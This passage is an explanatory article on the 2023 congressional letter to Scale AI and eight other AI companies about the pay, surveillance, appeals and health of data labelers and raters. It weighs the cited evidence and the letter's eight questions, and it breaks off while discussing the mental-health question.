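# The 2023 congressional letter to Scale AI and eight other companies on AI data workers

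## The letter, its senders and its nine recipients

On 13 September 2023 eight members of the United States Congress wrote to the heads of nine technology companies about the people who label data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and rate the systems' output. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington State led the group. Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders and Representatives Jamaal Bowman, Katie Porter and Mark Pocan also signed. The members asked the companies eight groups of questions, on matters from pay to union rights, and requested written answers by 11 October.

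Senator Markey's office (2023) published the full six-page letter. It went to Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Arvind Krishna of IBM. All nine received the same text and questions. The members complained that millions of people do essential work for AI under constant surveillance, for low wages and without benefits, and that these conditions also make the resulting systems worse. They called this "ghost work", a phrase from the title of a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri.

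### Data work, and how a task reaches a worker

The members defined "data work" as preparing, cleaning and labeling data for AI training, and reviewing AI outputs. Labeling is the older and simpler part. For example, a worker draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph from a car's camera and tags the box "pedestrian". With enough labeled photographs, a driving system can learn to find pedestrians in unlabeled scenes.

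The work of reviewing outputs has grown with chatbots. When the letter went out, Ed Stackhouse had been a rater for Google for ten years, and his job included judging the quality and accuracy of answers from Bard, the company's chatbot at the time. Stackhouse (2023) put the pay at $14.50 an hour in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*. A developer can use ratings like these to check a model, or to train it further to give answers that raters score highly.

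AI developers often leave the hiring of data workers to vendors, companies that sell data work. A developer that needs a hundred thousand labeled images, for example, writes instructions and gives the job to a vendor. The vendor splits the job into small tasks and puts them on a digital labor platform, a website that distributes paid tasks to a dispersed workforce and handles review and payment. Workers log in, complete tasks and submit the results. A reviewer or software checks each result, and the platform credits the worker a fixed sum for each one that passes. The developer and the worker may not know each other's identities.

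The chain is shorter on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where clients, called requesters, can post tasks without a vendor and decide whether to accept or reject the work. In Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers write to AI firms about 'gruelling' work conditions*, Krystal Kauffman of Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for MTurk workers, described the worst case as a requester rejecting every submission, keeping the data and paying nobody. Kauffman said Amazon had not wanted to work with the group on a remedy.

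Payment by the piece also moves the cost of lost time onto the worker. Someone who does only ten-cent tasks that take ninety seconds each earns $4 an hour. If finding each task takes another thirty seconds, hourly earnings drop to $3, even though the client still pays ten cents per task. The members therefore could not simply ask the companies for a wage, because a company that buys by the piece may have no hourly wage to report unless somebody has measured how long the tasks take.

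### Buyers, a seller and a platform owner

Most of the nine recipients built AI models and bought the data work that went into them. Amazon built its own models, the Titan family, and also owned MTurk, which sold other companies access to workers.

Unlike the other recipients, Scale AI was in the business of data work. It sold labeled data and model testing to other companies, and it ran Remotasks, a platform whose workers were mostly outside the United States and which the Washington Post had investigated two weeks before the letter. Wang (2023), in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, told senators that December that Scale's "Data Engine" powered every leading large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), and named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. "Every leading" is a chief executive's sales language, but all four companies he named had received the letter, so at least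 half of the other eight recipients were buying from Scale.

The members wrote their definitions to cover such arrangements. "Data workers" meant anyone a company paid "directly or indirectly" for data work, whether as an employee, contractor, subcontractor or pieceworker. "Your company" included its contractors, subcontractors and the platforms it worked with. Under these definitions, a developer whose data workers were employed by a vendor could not truthfully reply that it had none.

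The definitions were so broad that two companies could have had to count the same worker. Both OpenAI and Scale AI, for example, would have had to count a Remotasks worker who rated answers for an OpenAI model. Adding up nine complete answers would therefore have overcounted the workforce, and only the companies' client lists could have shown by how much. The overlap would also have been useful, because a buyer and its supplier would have described the same workers separately and the members could have compared the two accounts.

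### The Insight Forum on the same day

The members timed their letter to the first of the "AI Insight Forums", a series of meetings meant to prepare for AI legislation, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held on 13 September. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer had invited all 100 senators and that the session was closed to the public. More than 60 senators from both parties attended, according to Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023). Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*.

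*Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023), a press release from Jayapal's office, presents the letter as a demand on chief executives who were about to appear in Congress. It lists Pichai, Altman, Zuckerberg and Krishna among those attending, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Bill Gates, the former head of Microsoft. It does not list Wang, anyone else from Scale AI, or anyone from Amazon or Inflection AI.

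The Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and the three senators who hosted the forums with him, confirmed this in May 2024 when it published a policy roadmap naming all participants. Nadella also attended, which brings the number of recipient companies at the forum to six. The three absent companies included both recipients that ran well-known platforms for data work. Wang attended a later forum on national security, held on 6 December. In his written statement for that meeting, eight weeks after the letter's deadline, he described Scale's labeling for carmakers and the Defense Department without mentioning the people who do it.

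The presidents of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild took part in the first forum, but nobody on the Working Group's list of 31 names is identified as a data worker. Stackhouse had driven from North Carolina to Washington to tell lawmakers to trust Google's workers, not Google, on regulation. A later forum, on 1 November, dealt with AI and the workforce. Its published summary covers what AI may do to jobs and how employers should train their staff, but not the workers who help to make AI.

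### A match with the White House commitments

The members gave no reason for choosing these nine companies, but all nine had signed the voluntary AI commitments that President Biden's White House negotiated in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July, according to the fact sheet in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. IBM and Scale AI joined on 12 September, the day before the letter, in a second round that the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

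This overlap is weak evidence that the commitments influenced the choice of recipients. The second round had six other signers (Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI), and none of them received the letter. Any list of prominent AI companies that September would have included most of the nine anyway. The members did not mention the commitments, and a letter with 21 footnotes and eight signatures was presumably well under way before IBM and Scale AI signed them.

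The commitments do not mention data workers. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and help users recognize AI-generated sound and images. The word "workers" appears once, in a promise to support training that helps students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is the same on this point.

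Yet the first promise depends on this kind of labor. It commits the companies to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. Red-teamers read and judge a model's outputs, which arguably makes them data workers under the members' definition, and Wang said red-teaming was one of the services Scale sold to the leading developers. The White House had therefore obtained a promise of more of this work, with no terms for the workers. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than those that already existed, whereas the members asked about data work going back to 2020.

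### What the members could compel

The companies did not have to answer the letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a briefing by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, explains that individual members may seek voluntary cooperation from private persons but may not open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. A subpoena legally binds its recipient to hand over records or testify, and the power to issue one belongs to committees. Nearly all House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate chairs first need the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the other party.

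Seven of the eight signatories were Democrats, and the eighth, Sanders, was an independent who caucused with them. Republicans controlled the House in 2023, so none of the four representatives chaired a committee. Democrats controlled the Senate, and two of the four senators chaired full committees. Wyden chaired Finance, and Sanders chaired Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, whose jurisdiction includes working conditions. Markey also sat on Sanders's committee.

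Neither of them used the position here. All eight signed only as "United States Senator" or "Member of Congress". A chair's title would not have made the letter binding. The law professor David Rapallo explains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (2026) that a voluntary request has no legal force until a subpoena backs it, even when it comes from a majority chair. Sanders could have asked the committee for subpoena power. Rapallo cites the committee's rules from an earlier Congress, which allowed members to vote to give the chair that power for a particular investigation.

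Lawyers disagree about how much authority a single member of Congress has. The legislative branch generally holds that every member may make inquiries and conduct oversight. The Justice Department's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* reserves oversight for each house and its committees, and treats a lone member's letter as a request that an agency may answer at its discretion. This dispute is about government agencies and makes little difference to a private company, because neither side thinks that one member, or eight, can force a reply.

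A company that ignored the letter therefore broke no law and risked no fine. Penalties apply only when someone defies a subpoena. The full House or Senate can then vote to send the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington as criminal contempt, or to authorize a civil suit. Such votes are rare. Rapallo counts 23 floor votes for contempt in either chamber between 1980 and 2022.

Companies often answer congressional requests even when they are not compelled to. Rapallo cites a House committee's two-year investigation of drug prices, which obtained 1.5 million pages of internal documents without issuing a subpoena. The comparison overstates the letter's leverage, because that committee could have issued subpoenas if the drug companies had refused. The nine recipients of the data-work letter had to consider bad publicity and the goodwill of eight legislators, two of whom could call on a committee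 if they chose.

The members asked for written responses but neither said they would publish them nor asked the companies to. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress, so a reply sent to Markey's or Jayapal's office would stay private unless the company or one of the members released it. The lack of a published answer is therefore weak evidence that a company never sent one.

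## The evidence the letter cited, including the Remotasks reporting

The letter's footnotes cite academic studies, news investigations, a book, a worker group's report and one tweet, which is cited twice. Most of the specific evidence is about Amazon's MTurk, Scale AI's Remotasks, one vendor in Kenya and the raters who work on Google's AI.

| Claim in the letter | Footnotes | Where the evidence comes from |
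|---|---|---|
| Median wage of $1.77 an hour on MTurk | 10 | Work logs from MTurk, 2014 to 2017 |
| No health insurance or benefits for most workers | 11 | Gray and Suri's 2019 book |
| Up to a third of working time unpaid | 12 | One week of tracking on MTurk |
| Unexplained non-payment | 13 | MTurk, and Remotasks in the Philippines |
| Surveillance, and lockouts without human appeal | 14 | MTurk, Remotasks and the freelance site Upwork |
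| Traumatic content and mental illness | 15, 17 | Kenyan workers reviewing text for OpenAI |
| Penalties for organizing | 16 | Raters for Google's AI |
| Less accurate and more biased AI | 3, 4, 18–20 | A tweet, a conference paper and a BBC article |
| Risks to consumer privacy | 5, 21 | A 2018 blog post |

### The $1.77 wage

For the wage, the members cited *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk* (Hara, Milland and colleagues, 2019), which reports average hourly earnings of $3.01 for workers in the United States and $1.41 for those in India. The $1.77 figure comes from a larger study by several of the same researchers, *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers’ Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018).

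The 2018 study used logs from a browser extension that showed MTurk workers what tasks paid per hour. The extension recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017, mostly from late 2015 to late 2016. The workers had chosen to install it, so they may not be typical. People who track their hourly pay may be skilled at avoiding bad tasks, but half of these workers logged about six hours of work or less, and some were probably still learning.

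The extension recorded when a worker accepted a task and when they submitted it, but not what they did in between. To get $1.77, the researchers added up these intervals for each worker, divided the worker's total pay by the total time, and took the median across workers. This method understates hourly pay when people accept several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. Suppose a worker accepts three ten-cent tasks at noon and submits them at 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06. The intervals add up to twelve minutes, which gives $1.50 an hour, but only six minutes have passed, so the real rate is $3 an hour.

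Hara and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. Merging overlapping tasks into single stretches of work raised the median hourly wage to $2.11. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as working time, it came to $1.99. The members used the lowest of the three estimates, but all three are close to $2. By the method that gave $1.77, only about 4% of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

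The researchers also reported a median of $3.18 that excludes unpaid work. This median is taken across stretches of work rather than across workers, so it isn't directly comparable to the $1.77.

Abandoned tasks are a bigger source of doubt about the $1.77 figure. Workers gave up on about 13% of tasks without submitting them, and these unpaid tasks took up 32% of all recorded hours. Half of them lasted less than half a minute, but the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones must account for most of the time. Workers had probably left some of these open and forgotten them, in which case $1.77 is somewhat too low.

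The figure also covers everything people did on MTurk, including academic surveys. Pay varied widely by task. The median was $1.24 an hour for transcribing data and $8.94 for a category that included sorting images and rating products and videos. Both kinds of work can supply training data, but sorting and rating are closer to what the members meant by data work.

### Unpaid time

The claim about unpaid time comes from *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) by Toxtli, Suri and Savage. Suri also co-wrote the book on ghost work that the members cited. For the study, 100 MTurk workers ran a browser extension for a week while completing 40,903 tasks. The extension logged which MTurk page a worker had open and whether they were typing or moving the mouse. The researchers counted time on completed tasks as paid, and time spent searching for tasks, messaging requesters, checking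 earnings or working on tasks that expired before the worker could submit them as unpaid. They left breaks and time spent reading instructions out of both totals because earlier studies disagree about how to classify them.

The median worker spent 1 hour 7 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activity, and the median unpaid share was 33%. Median pay was $3.76 an hour for paid time alone and $2.83 once unpaid time was included.

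The members wrote that "as much as a third" of workers' time is unpaid, which reads as an upper limit, but 33% was the median, so about half of the workers had a larger unpaid share. The unpaid share was about 20% for the 21 workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge, which gives access to better tasks, and 43% for the rest. The members also listed training among the unpaid activities, but Toxtli and colleagues did not measure it.

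The calculation of the $1.77 wage already includes the hours people spent on abandoned and rejected tasks, so cutting it by another third would count some unpaid time twice.

The letter's own footnotes included a more recent check on both. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates digital labor platforms, surveyed 250 people who worked on MTurk, Remotasks and three similar platforms between February and May 2023 (Fairwork, 2023). They reported average earnings of $2.15 an hour and spent 27% of their time on unpaid activities. The survey covered 51 countries and did not aim to be representative, but it suggests that the older MTurk figures were still roughly right for this kind of platform. The members cited the report only to support the general complaint that many companies had sidestepped their duties to workers.

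### Missing pay and closed accounts

The members cited two sources in footnote 13 to support their statement that many workers periodically go unpaid without explanation. One was Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), which collects testimony from MTurk workers. In it, a worker recalled that a single requester had rejected all of their roughly 57 tasks, which lowered their approval rating to 96%. Many requesters accept only workers with high ratings, so rejections limit a worker's future work as well as their pay. A worker with 57 rejections needs about 5,700 tasks in total to get back to 99%.

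Testimony like this cannot show how many workers experience mass rejections. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30% of the tasks in their data, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. Mass rejections may be rare across MTurk and still seriously harm the workers affected.

The other source was the Washington Post's investigation of Remotasks, published on 28 August 2023. Tan and Cabato (2023), in *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, reported from Cagayan de Oro, a city in the southern Philippines. They interviewed 36 current and former taskers, and all but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled pay for work they had finished. Several described particular losses:

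- Charisse, 23, spent four hours on a task that was meant to pay $2 and received 30 cents, less than 8 cents an hour.
- Jackie, 26, worked for three days on a project he expected to earn him $50, and got $12. That is $4 a day, in a country where the minimum wage was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region.
- Benz, 36, had built up more than $150 when Remotasks removed him from the platform. He said he never got the money.
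- Joseph confronted a supervisor in 2020 about unpaid tasks and found himself locked out of his account the next day.

Besides conducting interviews, the reporters saw payment records and financial statements. In July 2023, they also saw an internal messaging platform where supervisors often posted notices of late or missing payments. Some projects had several notices in a single month. Supervisors sometimes blamed late or inaccurate work and sometimes gave no reason.

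Finished work on Remotasks passed through several levels of checking before teams in the United States evaluated it. If those teams rejected it, taskers said, the worker might have to redo it, accept as little as 2% of the original price, or get nothing. In its terms, Remotasks reserved the right to withhold payment for work it considered inaccurate.

Rates had also fallen. Taskers said they could at first earn as much as $200 a week. In 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, pay on some projects dropped from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to a former employee of Scale's Philippine subsidiary whom the reporters called Doy. Other workers and screenshots of project assignments also indicated a steep fall. Hourly pay does not necessarily fall as much as the rate per task, since tasks can also get shorter. But taskers said they often earned far below the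 minimum wage, though at times they made more.

Doy said staff had passed on complaints for years. Executives sometimes told staff to assure taskers that the company was working on a payment problem even when it was not.

The members used little of the Post's investigation in their letter. In footnote 13, they cited it as evidence of unexplained non-payment. Footnote 14 opens with "Id.", legal shorthand for the preceding citation, which here includes both the Post and Turkopticon. It supports the claim that some workers, supervised by algorithms, are locked out or have their pay withheld with no chance to appeal to a human. The members left out the fall in rates, the individual cases and the comparison with the minimum wage. The name Remotasks appears only in the web address in footnote 13.

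The claim about lockouts fits MTurk better than Remotasks. Turkopticon described a worker who lost access to her account and earnings for two weeks because she and her son had worked on the same wifi network. Amazon did not respond to her appeal until Turkopticon stepped in, and then admitted a mistake. Taskers on Remotasks could reach human supervisors and a help center, but they said complaints led nowhere or got their accounts closed. Tan and Cabato did not report that algorithms had closed the accounts. Benz's case is more relevant to the letter's question about the money workers forfeit when a company suspends them.

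Footnote 14 is also the citation for the letter's claim of constant surveillance through keystroke logs, screenshots and webcam photos. For this claim it adds a 2018 BuzzFeed News report on time-tracking software at Upwork, which was not among the nine recipients. One Upwork freelancer told Fairwork that she liked the screenshots because they help settle disputes with clients.

### One point out of ten

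Fairwork gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 in its 2023 ratings and gave MTurk 0. It scores platforms on five principles (pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation), with two points for each. A platform can earn the second point under a principle only if it has earned the first. Remotasks got its point for limiting insecurity and overwork, because a team at the company matched workers' profiles to new jobs, which reduced the time workers spent looking for tasks.

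Fairwork awards a point only when it finds clear evidence that a platform meets every part of a standard, so each of the nine points Remotasks missed can mean either bad practice or a lack of proof. Remotasks had a policy against discrimination, for instance, but got no point for fair management. The first management point requires a platform to explain every penalty, let workers contest it and accept appeals from workers whose accounts it has closed. The first pay point requires it to ensure that clients cannot avoid paying for completed work. Fairwork could not confirm that Remotasks met either standard. Taskers in the Philippines had complained about both areas.

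### Scale AI's side

Anna Franko, a Scale AI spokesperson, told Tan and Cabato that payment delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare," that the pay system was continually improving, and that trained specialists reviewed pay disputes. Franko also said that the company was disappointed in Fairwork's report and that it had always designed data annotation as flexible gig work.

Scale AI gave a further account in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), published on 7 September, ten days after the investigation and six days before the letter. The company said that most workers were part-time or supplementing another income, and that its economists analyzed pay every quarter, considering local rent, healthcare and transport costs. It reported that in an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 workers, nearly 75% rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5, and over 80% rated flexibility that highly. It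 also said that workers had access to 24-hour support, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline.

The survey fairly answers anyone who treats the 36 interviews as representative of the whole workforce. Remotasks advertised more than 240,000 taskers, and reporters who investigate complaints tend to meet people who have them. The support channels are also evidence against the claim that workers cannot appeal to a human, if taken literally.

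But the statement does not rebut the taskers' central complaint that they did not receive the amounts they had been offered, because the quarterly analyses concern the rates Scale set. Scale AI published no rates and no count of delayed or withheld payments, and did not mention the fall in pay in 2021 or what happens to the balance in a closed account. It also did not say how it chose the people it surveyed. If it asked only active workers, it would have missed people like Benz, and even workers who were satisfied overall could still have lost money.

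Scale could have backed its claim that payment problems were "exceedingly rare" with figures from its own payment records. The messages the reporters saw suggest that such problems were routine on at least some projects.

### Trauma, organizing and model quality

The members wrote that data workers see descriptions or images of torture, rape and murder with little psychological support, and that many develop anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. As evidence, they cited two news investigations, in TIME and the Wall Street Journal, about Kenyans who reviewed content for OpenAI. The TIME story, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers.

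From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a vendor with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen Sama employees labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a tool to detect them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, one-to-one or in groups. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

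This evidence of harm is detailed, but it covers only one vendor and one of the nine recipients. Perrigo said in an interview in CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that Sama was the only outsourcer known to have done such work for ChatGPT. Sama had stopped that work in early 2022, more than a year before the letter.

The members offered less evidence for their claim that companies often penalize organizing. They cited one Fast Company article about raters who lost their jobs after helping to win a raise for people working on Google's AI. They did not mention that the raters' employer, the vendor Appen, later took them back. Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the firings and reinstatement as part of a wider pattern of swift retaliation in the tech industry in the institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*.

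The letter's argument that bad working conditions make AI worse has the weakest sources. For the claim that raters have too little time to judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe, the members cited a tweet from the account @AlphabetWorkers. They said "one study" found that YouTube had banned LGBTQ content because its raters lived in a country that censored such material, but the footnote leads to a BBC article. For the privacy claim, they cited a blog post by a company that sells privacy software. The overall argument is plausible, and Hara and colleagues refer to earlier research linking poor conditions on online work platforms with low-quality work and high turnover. The letter includes no measurement of how working conditions affected any recipient's AI system.

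### Mechanical Turk as a stand-in for nine companies

The main weakness of the evidence is its dependence on MTurk. The wage logs end in January 2017, almost six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the study of unpaid time appeared a year before the release. Neither study could have captured the work of rating chatbot answers as it existed in 2023. The members gave no dates for either study in the text of the letter.

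The arrangements also differed. On MTurk each requester judges the work, while on Remotasks the company's own teams judged it and could withhold pay. Sama's employees in Kenya earned a monthly salary, and Stackhouse, the Google rater, earned about eight times the MTurk median. One cannot assume that a wage from one of these settings applies to another. For Anthropic, Inflection AI and IBM, the members made no specific claim about working conditions.

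The letter's text gives a wage figure only for MTurk. The members could also have included Sama's pay for the OpenAI work and Fairwork's 2023 average, which included workers on Remotasks, since their footnotes led to both.

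## The eight questions and what a full answer would contain

The members had detailed evidence about only a few of the nine companies, but they asked all nine the same eight questions. Three definitions above the questions determined how much each company had to report.

### Whose workers a company had to count

The definition of data work closely matches one in Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), a white paper the lawmakers cited elsewhere in the letter. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Both definitions include reviewing AI outputs in real time, for example when a person checks a prediction the software rated as uncertain. Companies therefore had to report the people who keep a finished product running as well as those who prepare training data.

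Developers' papers show that the broad definition of "your company" would have made some recipients report on the same workers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired on Upwork and through Scale AI, who produced training examples and judged the models' answers. OpenAI had to report their pay and appeal rights even if Scale AI or Upwork handled both, and Scale AI had to report on its share of the team. Anthropic and Amazon also overlapped, because Anthropic hired workers on Amazon's MTurk to compare its models' answers, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

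Taken literally, the definition was too broad. If "your company" includes Scale AI, everyone who worked for Scale AI counts as having worked for OpenAI, even people who labeled street scenes for carmakers. The members presumably wanted only the work done for OpenAI, but they did not say so, and one developer could have reported 40 people while another reported a vendor's entire workforce.

A developer might also not have known the answers. Partnership on AI notes that clients do not always see how their vendors employ people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that, for one experiment, Anthropic left the qualification, training and payment of participants to the vendor Surge AI. A full answer from Anthropic would have required records from Surge.

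### Figures, documents and descriptions

Questions 2 to 7 contain 27 lettered sub-questions. In only three of them (2a, 3b and 4c) did the members ask for figures.

| Question | Figures | Names and documents | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public information | None | Anything already public | Plans for more openness |
| 2. Use of data workers since 2020 | Workers per year, by type of engagement | Vendors, platforms, countries, products, work policies, training documents | How the company selects and trains workers |
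| 3. Living wage | Required hourly rates since 2020 | Pay policies | Checks on platforms, method for setting pay per task |
| 4. Discipline and appeal | Yearly sums forfeited by suspended workers | None | Human review, appeals, help with tasks |
| 5. Health | None | None | Mental-health support, compensation for injuries, benefits |
| 6. Accuracy and bias | None | None | Risks from working conditions, time limits, training, checks for bias |
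| 7. Privacy | None | Privacy policy for workers' data | Surveillance of workers, protection of consumers' data |
| 8. Organizing | None | None | Standards, policies or procedures |

An honest answer to question 1 could have been short, because developers published little about data workers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that only one developer, Stability AI, both acknowledged using outside data workers and disclosed their wages. Stability AI had not received the letter.

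In question 2, the members asked for basic facts about the workforce. The most useful part was 2a, which requested a headcount for each year since 2020, split into employees, contractors, subcontractors, independent contractors and pieceworkers, with the names of any vendors that employed them. The members did not ask for hours worked, and headcounts alone can mislead because someone who tried a platform for an hour counts as much as someone who worked on it full time. They asked which countries the workers were in (2f), but not how many worked in each.

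They also asked for copies of written policies on data work (2g). Alphabet had at least one, because its AI laboratory DeepMind had adopted Partnership on AI's guidelines across the organization. A full answer would have included the provisions specific to DeepMind, which the public version of the guidelines leaves out, according to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*.

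### Pay

In question 3, the members asked how each company ensures that data workers earn a living wage. They asked for its pay policies (3a), any hourly rates it had required since 2020 (3b), and the steps it takes to check that platforms follow its policies and labor law (3c). For piecework, they asked how the company sets a fair price per task, and suggested timing the task in a trial run, tracking workers' time, and using a living-wage calculator (3d). They also asked whether time estimates allow for training, messages to requesters, and breaks (3e).

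To see why these details matter, suppose a developer pays 50 cents for a task it expects to take three minutes (both figures are invented).

| Situation | Paid tasks per hour of work | Hourly pay | Relevant sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute goes into paid tasks | 20 | $10.00 | 3d: how did the company arrive at three minutes? |
| A third of all working time is unpaid | 13.3 | $6.67 | 3e: does the estimate include training and messages? |
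| Clients also reject a tenth of tasks without pay | 12 | $6.00 | Neither 3d nor 3e |

The unpaid third of working time matches the median that Toxtli and colleagues measured on MTurk. The rejection rate is much higher than the 0.6% that Hara and colleagues found there. With a 0.6% rejection rate, hourly pay would be $6.63.

Partnership on AI had already described what a good answer to 3d would contain. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) tell developers to run a trial, count the time workers spend on instructions, training and checking their work, and divide the local hourly living wage by the number of tasks a worker can finish in an hour. They also tell developers to keep tracking completion times and adjust pay. For workers to earn $10 for every hour of work, the developer in the example would have to pay 75 cents a task to cover the unpaid time, or about 83 cents to cover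 the rejections as well.

Question 3e covers only part of workers' unpaid time. It omits waiting and searching for tasks, even though the letter had earlier listed searching first among the unpaid activities. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Two-thirds said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

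Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), a questionnaire for developers, fills both gaps. It requires them to say whether workers' pay accounts for the time needed to find tasks and whether workers are paid for all completed work.

The bigger weakness of question 3 is that the members never asked what workers actually earned. A company could have answered every part truthfully without revealing effective hourly pay, meaning total pay divided by all time spent working. On MTurk, Hara and colleagues found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, while the median worker earned $1.77. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts every requester equally and leaves out abandoned tasks. A few requesters posted very large numbers of low-paid tasks, and one posted more than 400,000 of the tasks in the data. Several requesters could therefore report decent rates while most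 workers earned very little.

Anthropic's papers show what a truthful but incomplete answer might look like. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* says Surge AI paid workers at least $20 an hour "for active work", which leaves open how much unpaid time they spent between tasks. Anthropic's earlier paper on training an assistant says the company tried to pay workers "significantly above the minimum wage in California", but doesn't give their earnings. It also describes two good piecework practices that would have belonged in an answer to 3d. Anthropic raised the price of tasks that took longer and often gave bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems.

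The members could have asked for median hourly earnings in each country, with unpaid time counted in the hours. Fairwork's principles for AI companies, whose July 2023 version the members cited, similarly require that workers earn at least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, after costs such as equipment and internet access. Platforms could not have measured every unpaid minute, but they already knew when workers accepted and submitted tasks and how much those workers received.

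### Discipline and appeals

Question 4 concerns suspensions, withheld pay and other penalties. The members asked whether a human must review such decisions (4a), and whether a worker whom an algorithm flags can appeal to a human "in all cases" (4b). That wording made 4b harder to answer vaguely, since one flagged worker who could not appeal would disprove a "yes". They also asked whether workers with questions about their tasks can reach a human and get a timely, clear response (4d).

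Request 4c is the most specific in the letter. The members asked whether companies pay out all "stored wages", meaning earnings credited to a worker but not yet transferred, before suspending an account. Companies that did not were asked to state how much suspended workers had forfeited each year since 2020, so a full answer from them would need yearly figures rather than a general description.

Question 4c covers the loss described by Benz, the Remotasks worker who said he lost more than $150 when the company removed him. If his account is right, a full answer from Scale AI would have included that money. There is no evidence that the members drafted 4c with Remotasks in mind, and it does not cover most of the other losses that taskers there described. Charisse, for example, lost money because the platform paid her less than it had offered, not because it suspended her, so the total would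 not have included her loss.

The total would have been hard to interpret, because the members did not ask how many workers each company had suspended. A forfeited $100,000 could mean $20 each for 5,000 people or $2,000 each for 50. Some of the money might have belonged to fraudulent accounts, and Partnership on AI's guidelines allow non-payment in obvious cases of fraud. It is also unclear whether "forfeited" includes money a platform later returns. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a colleague whose balance of nearly $1,000 disappeared and who got his account back two years later.

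Suspended workers also lose income they would have earned, which question 4c does not cover. In the same survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended.

The members did not ask whether companies tell workers why they were suspended. A worker who does not know the accusation has little to say in an appeal, even if a human reviews it. Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, told the survey's organizers that "we are never told what happened" after a suspension. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labor agency, adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 that covers both explanations and appeals. Under the convention, platforms must explain seriously harmful automated decisions in writing if a worker asks. They must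 also involve a human in reviewing non-payment, suspension and deactivation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*.

### Physical and mental health

In question 5a, the members asked companies to describe any mental-health resources or benefits they offer to workers who deal with traumatizing content. Sama's statement about its therapists would have been an acceptable answer, even though workers there disputed it. Companies would have given a better indication of whether the support worked by reporting how many workers were exposed to such content and how many had received counseling.

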